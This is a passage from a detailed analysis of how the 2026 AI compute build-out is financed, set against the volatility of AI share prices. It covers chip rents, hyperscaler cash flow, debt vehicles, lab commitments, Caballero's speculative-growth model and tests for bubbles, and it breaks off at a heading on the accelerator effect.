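Demand for open-weight models may also keep older chips useful. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* makes this argument and estimates that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. However, Ornn has a commercial interest in the trade in older chips.

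A less reassuring explanation, from the financial website ZeroHedge and also reported by Sing Tao Daily, is that lenders have become less willing to finance chip purchases, so some companies that wanted to buy chips now have to rent them. If so, rising rents partly reflect tighter credit. CoreWeave's bond yields fit this account, but the chip shortage is much better documented.

One year of high rents is not enough to show how long chips last. The H100 still rents for less than it did in September 2024, when the Silicon Data index began, so a buyer who expected 2024 prices to continue has earned less than planned.

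### How a surplus would shorten useful lives

When customers can get as many new chips as they want, the price of new chips limits what an old one can earn. Suppose a new chip does three times as much work as an old one and rents for $6 an hour. Customers should pay no more than $2 an hour for the old chip. If a surplus halves the new chip's rent to $3, the old one can rent for at most $1. If the next generation does three times as much work as that new chip for the same $3, the limit drops to 33 cents, which is less than the 40 cents an hour it costs to run the old chip.

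In a shortage, this limit hardly applies, because a customer who cannot get a new chip has to bid for an old one. The same hardware can therefore have a long useful life in 2026 and a much shorter one if supply catches up. Owners would all be affected at once, since they hold similar chips and would all be looking for customers.

Long contracts protect a chip owner from a surplus as long as its customers can pay. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, says the company's multi-year contracts last longer than the period over which it depreciates its chips. A company that rents out chips by the hour would start losing revenue within weeks of a surplus.

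A shortage of electricity could also force old chips out while they still cover their running costs. If a site has no spare power and a new rack would earn three times as much from the same supply, the owner may do better by replacing the old one. Old chips are therefore most valuable when new chips are harder to get than power, and owners may retire them early if chip production catches up with demand before the grid does.

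## Who pays for the build-out

Someone has to pay for chips and data centres years before they earn back their price. Until 2026, the hyperscalers covered most of their spending with cash from search, shopping, software and advertising. That cash no longer covers it, so the build-out increasingly depends on lenders, new shareholders and suppliers.

### Cash from operations

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. If it is negative, the company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares to keep investing. The company can still report a profit, because depreciation spreads the cost of its chips over several years.

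In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined operating cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had grown about 23% a year since 2023, while their capex had grown about 70% a year. At those rates, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and it did. The first four companies alone spent about $26 billion more than their operations brought in that quarter, according to figures reported by 王馨霖 (2026) in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, and Oracle's capex had already passed its operating cash flow.

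| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | When capex would overtake operating cash on Epoch AI's trends |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5bn | Around mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1bn | First quarter of 2027 |
| Meta | −$2.1bn | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6bn | Third quarter of 2028 |

Meta's free cash flow turned negative a year earlier than its trend implied. Alphabet's turned negative three quarters early, at −$5.9 billion in the second quarter.

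Free cash flow for a single quarter can be misleading. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion EU fine and built up a stock of TPUs to sell, while late deliveries from suppliers held down Microsoft's spending. Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter, so the combined figure could briefly turn positive again. But Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow, which evens out seasonal swings, fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion in a year.

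If capex and operating cash started equal and kept growing at 70% and 23% a year, outside money would have to cover 28% of capex after one year and 48% after two. Analysts expect a smaller gap. In Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026), the five companies' yearly capex rises by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, and their cash by roughly $340 billion. The rating agency S&P expects the same five companies and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

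When a company invests its own cash badly, its shareholders bear the loss. Lenders cannot withdraw this cash, but weaker advertising or cloud sales would reduce it.

### Bonds and private credit

In its November Financial Stability Report, the US Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of new debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports another estimate, of $599 billion in AI-related borrowing for the year. The two totals cover different kinds of debt, and the Fed's excludes some private deals. The five hyperscalers issued between $228 billion and $296 billion of bonds, so other companies did more than half of the borrowing.

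Lending to a hyperscaler is fairly safe. The company must pay its bondholders before its shareholders, and it can do so with revenue from other businesses, such as search or online shopping. If AI disappoints, shareholders would therefore lose money first.

Companies could find it harder to fund AI by selling bonds because AI already accounts for so much of the borrowing in that market. Advanced computing makes up about 31% of this year's investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. Investment-grade bonds are those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Many funds limit how much they hold in one industry, so some may stop buying AI companies' bonds even if they still think AI is a good investment. A general rise in interest rates would also make borrowing more expensive.

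High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier data-centre debt, according to the Fed. In private credit, investment funds negotiate loans directly with a company, and the funds' investors bear the loss if it defaults. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the wider network of technology companies, developers, private lenders and utilities. Much of that is probably lending to strong companies, so the total is a poor guide to what the banks could lose.

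Private credit shrinks when investors want their money back. Investors have begun pulling out of business development companies, funds that lend mainly to smaller firms. More money is leaving these funds than entering them, and they are limiting withdrawals, according to 樊志菁's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a summary of the Fed's report.

Developers will also have to replace many of today's loans in three to five years (Fortune, 2025). Suppose a developer then owes $1 billion, but rents have fallen and lenders will offer only $700 million against the building. The developer would have to find the other $300 million or give up the building, even after making every payment on time.

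### Vehicles that borrow against a lab's promise

A special-purpose vehicle is a company set up for one transaction. In AI, it typically borrows money to buy hardware, leases the hardware to a lab and repays its lenders from the rent. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a vehicle that will buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Investors committed $34.5 billion in three portions.

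| Tranche | Size | Yearly interest | Protection for lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Repaid before B; Broadcom covers shortfalls |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Repaid before B; Broadcom covers shortfalls |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | None from Broadcom |

Broadcom, which benefits from TPU sales, could owe at most $29 billion. If Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $15 billion, the A lenders would get that $15 billion plus another $15 billion from Broadcom, and the B lenders would lose everything. If the racks sold for $32 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion.

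The actual debt should stay below $34.5 billion, because the vehicle borrows in stages as racks arrive and Anthropic's rent pays down the earlier loans. But if Anthropic defaulted, the racks might well sell for little, since a default would be most likely when demand for compute was weak.

Other financing vehicles have borrowed $15.2 billion to build five data centres for Anthropic. The neocloud Fluidstack will rent them, and Google will cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google's support begins only when the lease does. Until then the lenders, who charge 7.75% interest, depend on the developer to finish the building. Fluidstack's lease there lasts ten years but Anthropic's TPU lease lasts only five, so someone will probably have to fill the building with a second generation of chips.

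Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Investors lent nearly $50 billion, including $4.5 billion without a guarantee, for a programme that Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. That is good evidence about deals of this size, but Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. On the same terms, 20 gigawatts would need about $690 billion of debt, as much as the Fed's total for this year. Broadcom's guarantees could reach $580 billion.

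Guarantees like these let a strong company support a weaker one without adding to its own reported debt. The Fed counts more than $3 trillion of such obligations at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. More than $1 trillion of this is for leases that have not started. The rest is mainly residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which require a customer to pay for what it ordered even if it doesn't use it. Under a residual value guarantee, if Nvidia guaranteed that a chip would be worth $10,000 in three years and it sold for $4,000, Nvidia would owe $6,000.

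The $3 trillion includes payments many years away, and the companies will get chips and buildings in return for much of it, so it is not a forecast of losses. The seven companies' ordinary debt should pass $800 billion by the end of the year. The Bank of England's estimate of just over $4 trillion for hyperscalers includes both kinds of obligation.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues in *Data Centers* that this way of financing increases borrowing and makes risks harder to see, while protecting the hyperscalers' credit ratings. That protection would weaken if rating agencies treated more of these commitments as debt. S&P already says it is watching debt-like commitments.

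### Selling shares

Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, as Gerut reports. Alphabet doesn't have to repay this money, but its existing shareholders now own a smaller part of the company. They share any loss with the new shareholders.

Alphabet may need to raise a lot more money. Its operations generated about $42 billion in cash in the third quarter, a rate of roughly $170 billion a year, while its capex is expected to reach $300 billion in 2027. Even if its operating cash grew by 23%, it would fall around $90 billion short of capex, which is more than the June sale raised.

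Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). Meta has not announced a sale of these shares, and it has more than $82 billion in cash and securities. That would cover negative free cash flow for almost ten years at Meta's third-quarter rate, or about seven months at Amazon's.

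Raising money by selling shares gets more expensive as the share price falls. A company worth $2 trillion can raise $80 billion by selling new shares equal to 4% of its value. If its value halves, it has to sell shares equal to 8% to raise the same sum.

### What Anthropic has lost and what it has promised

*AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) explains that a lab loses money if it buys too much capacity and loses customers to a rival if it buys too little. Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show the cost of these choices, though most of its reported net losses are non-cash.

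| | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Operating loss | over $8bn | $0.6bn |
| Net loss | $42bn | $23.3bn |

*'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that $34 billion of the 2025 net loss was an accounting charge. In the third quarter of 2026, most of the net loss was a charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. For example, an investor might lend a company $1 billion with the right to exchange the loan for 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, that 1% is worth $3 billion, and the company may have to record a $2 billion loss even though no cash has left it. The other shareholders bear the cost, because they give up shares for less than they are now worth.

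The operating loss is a better measure of whether the business pays for itself, although it also includes some non-cash expenses. By that measure, Anthropic is close to breaking even, and it made an operating profit in the second quarter. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025. That was $1.59 for every dollar of revenue, compared with 58 cents in the latest quarter.

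Anthropic's future commitments are a greater risk than its present losses. *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026), citing the company's filing, puts the commitments at about $895 billion and says more than $435 billion of that is non-cancellable. The non-cancellable part alone equals more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter pace, or about two years if revenue tripled. Smaller totals in the press, such as the $417 billion of future leases in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026), cover only some of the commitments.

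Anthropic published a prospectus in October ahead of a planned share sale. In *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, Almazora (2026) expected the sale after the November midterm elections. Press reports suggested that the listing could value the company above $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, selling 3% would raise $60 billion, enough to pay for about a year and a half of compute at the third-quarter rate but less than a seventh of the commitments that Anthropic cannot cancel.

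### How much OpenAI still needs from investors

OpenAI accounts for more than $718 billion of the signed orders at Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to reporting by The Information that Zitron cites. That is about 18 years of revenue at OpenAI's third-quarter pace. If its revenue tripled in each of the next two years, the sum would equal two years of revenue at the new level.

For now, OpenAI's revenue does not cover its costs. After Microsoft takes its share, that revenue is about $4.5 billion a quarter less than OpenAI plans to spend on compute, before staff costs. By Zitron's figures, Microsoft earned about $10 billion from OpenAI in the third quarter, as much as OpenAI earned from all its customers.

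If OpenAI's revenue falls short of expectations, its investors lose money first. The cloud companies would then have to find other customers for the capacity they had built or ordered for OpenAI. OpenAI could lose access to funding well before it ran out of customers, because investors are paying for growth that its current sales cannot support.

### When a supplier funds its own customer

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it on the chip maker's products, which cost $2.5 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit. But it has paid out $12.5 billion and received $10 billion, so it has $2.5 billion less cash and has in effect exchanged chips for shares in the lab.

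| | Users want the lab's models | Users do not |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker's sales to the lab, year one | $10bn | $10bn |
| Lab's revenue from users, year two | $12bn | $2bn |
| Chip maker's sales to the lab, year two | $10bn, paid from the lab's revenue | None |
| Chip maker's cash after two years | +$5bn | −$2.5bn |
| Value of its stake | $10bn or more | $1bn |

If an AI lab would eventually have bought the chips anyway, a chip maker's investment in the lab brings forward real demand and lets the lab serve its users sooner. If not, the first year's sales make demand look stronger than it is. The chip maker's sales that year are the same in both cases, so outsiders have to look at how much the lab's users pay.

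Repeated investments are a worse sign than a single one. If the chip maker had to invest another $10 billion in year two to make the same sale, the lab's customers would still not be paying for the chips. In most real deals, the suppliers' investment covers only part of the purchase. Nvidia and Microsoft, for example, agreed to invest in Anthropic at most half of what it would spend on Azure.

A chip maker can also support its customers without giving them cash. According to 樊志菁's summary, makers of AI processors often guarantee the future value of chips that a customer uses as security for a loan, and often own shares in that customer. The Fed warns that such companies could be much more exposed to a downturn than their reported debts indicate. If the customer failed, the chip maker could lose the value of its shares in the customer, owe money on its guarantee and lose future sales all at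 once.

Suppliers can afford to finance their customers only while their own sales are strong, so their funding is likely to disappear when the labs need it most.

### Why neoclouds are the most exposed

A neocloud buys chips largely with borrowed money and has little other business to fall back on. If one buys $10 billion of hardware and borrows $8 billion of that at 12%, repaid in equal yearly instalments over five years, it owes its lenders $2.2 billion a year. With annual revenue of $4 billion and running costs of $1.4 billion, it would have $0.4 billion left after the loan payment.

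If revenue then falls by 15%, the neocloud is $0.2 billion short and may default. A hyperscaler that had bought the same hardware with its own cash would still collect $2 billion a year and recover its $10 billion in five years. That would be a poor investment, but no lender could seize the chips.

When the margin is this small, interest rates matter a great deal. At 16%, roughly what some CoreWeave bonds have recently yielded, the yearly payment would be $2.4 billion. CoreWeave's net interest already takes up 23% of its revenue. Anthropic's vehicle borrows most of its money at 5.75% because Broadcom backs it. This difference in borrowing costs may explain why The Information called capital the main bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, while Epoch AI found that a frontier lab could raise plenty of it.

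Neoclouds also depend on a few customers who could do without them. Zitron estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic account for at least $150 billion of obligations to neoclouds, but a long contract helps only if the customer can keep paying. Hyperscalers such as Microsoft rent from neoclouds when they are short of capacity, but they are building their own data centres and may not renew their contracts.

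If a neocloud defaults, its shareholders usually lose everything and its lenders can take the chips. The chips would probably be worth less by then, because the weak demand that caused the default would also have pushed rental prices down. Lenders know this, so they could stop financing new purchases as soon as rental prices began to fall.

### Are the promises worth anything?

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and prominent critic of the AI boom, thinks the industry is concealing a disaster. He adds the Fed's $3 trillion to Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments for a total of just over $4.6 trillion, though outsiders mostly do not know when these payments are due or which ones the companies can cancel. He also argues that the hyperscalers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to earn tens of billions, increasingly from two labs that may be unable to pay.

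The $4.6 trillion counts some of the same business more than once. If Anthropic owes Google $100 for computing and Google owes its suppliers $60 for the equipment, Zitron's method gives $160 of obligations. But Google can pay its suppliers out of Anthropic's $100. If Anthropic defaults, Google still owes $60 but can rent the equipment to someone else.

Zitron's argument about the dependence on two customers is stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the signed orders at AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle, by The Information's count. Defenders of the build-out cite such orders, which total about $1.8 trillion at the first three companies and rose 73% in a year to $677 billion at Microsoft. But an order from a lab that needs new investors every year is weaker evidence of demand than one from a profitable bank. Orders from other customers, perhaps $800 billion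 or more, are still substantial.

The hyperscalers' finances are better evidence against Zitron's argument than their order books. The Decoder notes that all five are profitable and all except Oracle have large cash reserves. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft could probably survive a default by either lab, and could stop the cash drain by ordering less. Of the $924 billion that Alphabet has agreed to buy, only $213 billion is due within a year. But that is more cash than its operations would generate in that time at their third-quarter pace, so even Alphabet cannot cut its spending as quickly as investors might change their minds.

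Oracle is the weakest of the five. It was the first to have capex exceed its operating cash flow, it has the smallest cash reserves, and OpenAI is one of its major customers. In those respects it is more like a neocloud than like Microsoft.

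## How expectations can sustain the boom or end it

High share prices can help bring about the growth that justifies them. Ricardo Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026) models mathematically how this could happen with AI. In his model, optimism raises the value of capital, which leads companies to build more of it, and the larger economy that results can make the optimists right. If investors lose confidence partway through, the resulting fall in investment bears out their pessimism.

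### Tobin's q and the decision to build

Tobin's *q* is the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it. If a data centre costs $100 million to build and investors value it at $110 million, its *q* is 1.1, and a developer gains $10 million by building another. If investors value it at $90 million, the developer loses $10 million by building another.

Caballero, an economist at MIT, assumes that investment responds to *q* as follows:

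growth rate of the capital stock = *ψ* × ln(*q*) − *δ*

Here *δ* is the share of capital that wears out each year, and *ψ* measures how strongly investment responds to valuations. With his illustrative values of 5% for *δ* and 3 for *ψ*, small changes in valuation have large effects.

| Tobin's *q* | Yearly growth of the capital stock |
|---|---|
| 1.10 | +24% |
| 1.05 | +10% |
| 1.017 | 0% |
| 1.00 | −5% |
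| 0.95 | −20% |

Valuations in turn depend on what capital earns and on the return its owners require. Suppose that each year the $100 million data centre earns $12 million after running costs and loses 5% of its value. Owners who require a 7% return will pay $100 million for it, because $12 million covers both the 7% return and the 5% loss. If they accept a 5% return instead, they will pay $120 million, which raises its *q* from 1 to 1.2 although the building and its customers are the same.

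### Why AI could prolong a boom

An investment boom normally weakens itself by lowering the return on further investment. If a delivery company with ten drivers buys an eleventh van, the van earns little because nobody is free to drive it. But if the company can also buy an AI driver, the eleventh van may earn as much as the tenth.

Caballero's model applies this idea to the whole economy. Capital can be ordinary equipment or AI that does workers' tasks. Once there is enough capital to make AI worthwhile, companies invest in both, and the return on capital stops falling and stays level until AI reaches a limit set by data, compute or companies' ability to use it.

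AI also shifts income from workers to the owners of capital. In the model, workers spend everything they earn, while owners save a larger share as they get richer. As savings grow, owners accept a lower return, which raises valuations and encourages more building.

### Three steady states

The model has three steady states, levels of capital at which investment only replaces what wears out. The figures below follow from Caballero's illustrative parameters.

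| Steady state | Capital stock | AI capacity in use | Workers' share of income | Yearly return on capital after depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | None | 67% | 1.4% |
| Middle | 1.7 | About a third | 58% | 0.7% |
| High | 3.5 | All | 46% | −0.4% |

The low and high states are stable. If the economy has slightly more capital than in either state, the extra capital lowers the return on capital more than it lowers the return owners require, so investment slows and the capital stock shrinks back.

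The middle state is a tipping point. AI keeps the return on capital level there, so a little extra capital lowers the return that owners require but not the return they earn. Capital becomes worth more than it costs, and companies build more. With slightly less capital, the process runs in reverse. The simple investment loop has a similar threshold at a loop gain of one, but in Caballero's model the outcome also depends on what investors believe.

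### How a loss of confidence becomes self-fulfilling

Suppose the economy starts in the low state and investors become optimistic about AI. Valuations jump at once, but capital takes years to build. The high valuations make it profitable to build more capital. As capital accumulates, companies deploy AI, owners grow richer and the return they require falls. Valuations can keep rising for a while even as the capital stock grows.

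Eventually *q* returns to its starting value of 1.017, but the economy now has 3.5 times as much capital. Even a completely successful boom therefore ends with valuations falling relative to the cost of capital, so a fall in *q* alone does not mean the boom has failed.

A loss of confidence partway through can send the economy back to the low state. Suppose capital has doubled and *q* is 1.10, so the capital stock is growing by 24% a year. If investors then lose confidence and *q* drops to 0.95, the capital stock starts to shrink by 20% a year, even though the technology and installed equipment have not changed. With less capital, companies deploy less AI. Owners become poorer and require a higher return, which justifies the lower valuations.

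This is why Caballero thinks high AI valuations can be both reasonable and fragile. The same stock of capital can lead up to the high state or back down, depending on how highly investors value it.

### What the model needs

The first requirement is that the return on AI fall within a certain range. In the calibration, capital earns about 5.8% a year before depreciation while companies are deploying AI. Owners need it to earn about 6.2% when deployment starts and 5.6% when it is complete. If AI earned much more, investment would be profitable even without optimism, and the low state would disappear. If it earned much less, confidence could not sustain the boom. Investors' expectations determine the outcome only between these limits, which are close together in this example.

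The second is that owners save more as they grow wealthier, and so accept a lower return.

The third is that adjustment costs (the extra costs of expanding quickly, such as paying more for scarce chips) must be neither too low nor too high. If anyone could build a data centre immediately at the normal price, investors would never pay much more than that for an existing one, so valuations could not rise enough to drive a boom. If building quickly were extremely expensive, only implausibly high valuations would make it worthwhile. Caballero proves that the boom path disappears at both extremes, but he does not estimate these costs for AI.

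He calls his paper "a possibility argument". It shows that a coherent economy could behave this way, but he does not claim that present valuations and investment fully fit the model.

### How well the model fits today's companies

AI substitutes for some labour, as its results on the Remote Labor Index show. But nobody has shown that the return on AI capital stays level as more of it accumulates. The rise in chip rents in 2026 doesn't show this either, because a shortage of chips would raise rents even if returns were about to fall.

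The weakest part is the falling return that owners require. In the high state, they accept losing 0.4% a year because the model assumes that people value wealth for its own sake. Real investors wanted higher returns in late 2026. The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5.05% on 1 December, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026), and neoclouds such as CoreWeave pay far more. High yields today do not refute Caballero's effect, because inflation accounts for much of the government yield and the effect would take years to build up, but companies still have to borrow at today's rates.

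The link between valuations and investment is strongest for frontier labs and neoclouds, which depend on outside investors. It is weaker for the hyperscalers, because they still fund most of their spending from their own operations.

Company valuations can also be a misleading measure of *q*. Much of Nvidia's market value comes from its chip designs and high profit margins, not from its buildings and equipment. Its shares could be worth many times the cost of its equipment even if one more data centre would lose money. Investment depends on the value of the next data centre, which outsiders can rarely observe.

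AI chips also lose value much faster than the capital in the model. If 30% of chips dropped out of use each year, as *GATE* assumes, *q* would have to stay at about 1.11 to keep the stock of chips from shrinking. A loss of confidence would then reduce that stock much sooner than in Caballero's example.

Adjustment costs could well be intermediate. Shortages have made rapid expansion expensive, yet the world's AI compute still tripled in 2025.

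The model leaves out debt and bankruptcy. It also assumes that investors do not allow for the chance of a crash. If they did, they would want a higher return, which would make the boom harder to sustain.

### What counts as a bubble

People who disagree about whether AI is a bubble may be using different definitions. Wang and Chen compare several.

| Type of bubble | What defines it | What is hard to establish |
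|---|---|---|
| Fundamental-value | The price exceeds the present value of expected cash flows | What AI will earn years from now |
| Rational | Investors knowingly pay extra because they expect to resell at a higher price | How much of the price depends on resale |
| Behavioural | Overconfident investors set the price, and sceptics cannot easily bet against them | Whether optimism reflects error or information |
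| Credit-driven | Borrowing and speculation push each other up | Who would bear the losses |
| Statistical | The price rises at an accelerating rate | Whether profits are accelerating too |

A rational bubble has to keep growing. Suppose a share sells for $100 but its future cash flows justify only $60. The other $40 pays no income, so investors who require a 10% return will hold it only if they expect it to grow to $44 in a year. With a one-in-five chance that it disappears during the year, it has to reach $55 if it survives.

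Caballero's boom is not a bubble under the fundamental-value definition, because future cash flows justify the prices as long as investors stay confident. After a crash, the same prices would look much too high. The definition therefore cannot show in advance whether a boom is a bubble if cash flows depend on confidence.

A bubble can also form around a useful technology. Wang and Chen cite research by Greenwood and colleagues, who found that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices made a crash more likely but did not reliably predict low average returns. A buyer could therefore be right that AI shares are a good investment on average and still face a high risk of a large loss.

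### Ways to test for one

Wang and Chen's study, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, proposes combining several tests, since each can mislead by itself.

One measure of whether a share is overpriced is the difference between the natural logarithms of its price and its estimated value. If a share costs $100 and the estimate is $60, the difference is 0.51. If the estimate is $90, the difference is only 0.11. A large and growing difference is a warning, but it may also mean that the estimate is too low.

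Explosive-growth tests check whether a price tends to rise by larger amounts the higher it already is, without requiring an estimate of what the asset is worth. Repeating the check over many periods dates the start and end of each explosive episode. The tests could flag a company whose profits are growing very fast even if it isn't overpriced. Anthropic's revenue, for example, grew twelvefold in a year.

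Another way to detect a bubble is to look for prices that rise ever faster, with swings that become more frequent as a possible turning point approaches. Newer versions add a measure of hype taken from news and other text. The results can change with the dates a researcher chooses, and a model trained on past bubbles may not detect a new one.

The last test is the payback calculation for AI hardware, which depends on the assumed life and utilisation of the chips.

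Wang and Chen judge AI to be "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They base this on other people's evidence up to May 2026, and did not run any of these tests on AI shares themselves.

### A verdict for each layer

Their most useful suggestion is to judge the industry in parts, because chip makers, cloud companies and start-ups earn money in different ways.

| Layer | What supports its value | What could make prices too high | Judgement in May 2026 |
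|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large sales and high margins | Customers may order too much during a shortage; rivals may design their own chips | Leading companies have strong support |
| Cloud platforms | Existing customers and strong finances | Companies may build to keep up with rivals, at low returns | Leading companies have strong support |
| Data centres and power | Scarce sites and electricity | Loans may outlast the hardware | Speculative projects look bubble-like |
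| Frontier models | Fast revenue growth | High compute costs and cheaper competing models | Highly valued private labs look bubble-like |
| Applications | Useful software for particular jobs | Customers can switch easily | Companies with thin profits look bubble-like |
| Agents and start-ups | A chance of very large gains | Valuations far ahead of sales, unreliable products | Bubble-like where value depends on distant gains |

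The judgements about labs have become outdated fastest. Anthropic has since published detailed accounts and sold shares to the public, so investors can check much more than they could in May. The support for the top two layers also depends on whether the labs can keep paying for compute.

### Share prices in autumn 2026

The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and Nvidia's shares both reached record highs on 6 October. By the end of the month, fears about big technology companies' spending had helped cut $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. AI shares fell worldwide for two days in early November, then partly recovered, according to AsiaOne's *AI stocks halt their brutal, worldwide sell-off* (2026).

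The worst day was 20 November, when the S&P 500 fell 3.7% (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*) and Nvidia fell 14% (Inquisitr, 2026, *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off*). At its lowest point of the autumn, Nvidia had lost nearly half its value since the October record. By 1 December it had recovered to 34% below that record.

AI stocks fell again on 4 December, with Nvidia losing 8.1% and CoreWeave 12%, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Investors' doubts about AI profits had grown after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets for the fourth quarter. Asian markets fell the most worldwide that day because AI companies make up more of their value.

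These falls only partly test Caballero's model, because more than confidence changed. The report about OpenAI was news about sales, and investors also expected the US Federal Reserve to raise interest rates.

The closest example of a pure loss of confidence came on 12 November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a scandal and questions about how Nvidia chips had reached China. *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the shares opened more than 14% lower before recovering to a 7% loss, although his departure did not change the company's chips or its orders that morning. Huang's surprise return later helped the shares recover. The fall may not have been purely a loss of confidence, since investors had reason to worry about export controls and about how well the company would do without him.

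The model also cannot reproduce a market that falls by half and then regains part of the loss. At a given level of capital, it allows a high valuation on the way up or a low one on the way down, with no uncertain period in between.

### Anthropic's debut in a falling market

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, a day when major US indexes hit seven-month lows. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at just over $97, about 17% above the offer price of $83. The company had sold about 980 million shares in the largest stock market listing on record. At the closing price, those shares were worth almost $14 billion more than Anthropic received for them.

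The debut shows that investors would still put a great deal of money into a frontier lab while selling other AI shares. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic is worth. The shares soon fell below $83, though they were back above it by 27 November, according to *Wall Street ends a chaotic week on high* (2026).

The chip layer, which Wang and Chen considered one of the best supported, therefore had some of the largest losses, while a frontier lab raised a record sum. Their ranking could still be right, because Nvidia had its own scandal, and even a very profitable company's shares can fall sharply if investors expected higher profits.

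### Did companies change their spending plans?

An earlier fall in technology shares, in July, had no visible effect on total spending. Subhani (2026) reports in *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* that large institutional investors sold technology shares at an unprecedented pace in the last week of that month, and that the Nasdaq had its worst July in 20 years. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent 22% more in the third quarter than in the second, by Fitzgerald's count. Their combined guidance for 2026 barely changed between July and October.

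It is too early to know whether the larger falls in November changed the four companies' spending plans. The companies gave their guidance in October, before those falls, and normally report fourth-quarter spending in late January or early February.

Guidance for 2027 will be a better test of the four companies' confidence than their fourth-quarter spending. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their full-year guidance of $720 billion to $740 billion leaves roughly $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, compared with $210 billion in the third. Spending level with the third quarter would therefore match what they had planned before the November falls. A fourth-quarter total well below $205 billion would be more significant, unless late deliveries explained it.

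Chip shipments remained strong. South Korea, home to SK Hynix and Samsung, exported a record $121.64 billion of goods in November, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and chips accounted for much of the increase. But customers would have ordered many of those chips before share prices fell, so the figure is a poor measure of new orders.

### Why share prices and capex can part

A share price depends on profits far into the future, so it can fall sharply without any change in the company's current sales or operations. Suppose a company will pay shareholders $1 a share next year and 5% more each year after that. If investors require an 8% return, the share is worth about $33. If they require 9%, it is worth $25, a quarter less.

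Contracts keep companies spending after investors lose confidence. Alphabet's commitments grew nearly eightfold in a year, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026). Managers may also keep spending because they think investors are wrong, or because they fear losing customers to a rival that keeps building. The chip shortage also discourages cuts, because a company that gives up its place in the queue may wait a long time for another.

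Capex can also fall while share prices rise. If a company cut wasteful spending, its shareholders might welcome the extra cash.

A company that pays for its compute by selling shares cannot keep its compute spending out of line with investors' expectations for long. If Anthropic had sold the same number of shares at $50 instead of $83, it would have raised about $49 billion instead of $81 billion. The difference of about $32 billion would cover more than nine months of compute at its third-quarter rate.

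OpenAI may be the most exposed to a loss of investor confidence, because its revenue does not cover its compute bill and it plans to go public in 2027. Shares in SoftBank, one of its early investors, swung from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one day of trading after the report that OpenAI was behind its targets. If investors still doubted those targets at the time of the listing, OpenAI would have to sell a larger part of the company or buy less compute. Buying less could slow its models' progress and its sales, as in Caballero's crash.

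## How slower growth could become a collapse in orders

Purchases of AI chips depend on both the level of demand for compute and how fast it is growing, so orders can fall even in a year when customers use more compute than ever. Economists call this the accelerator effect.

### The accelerator

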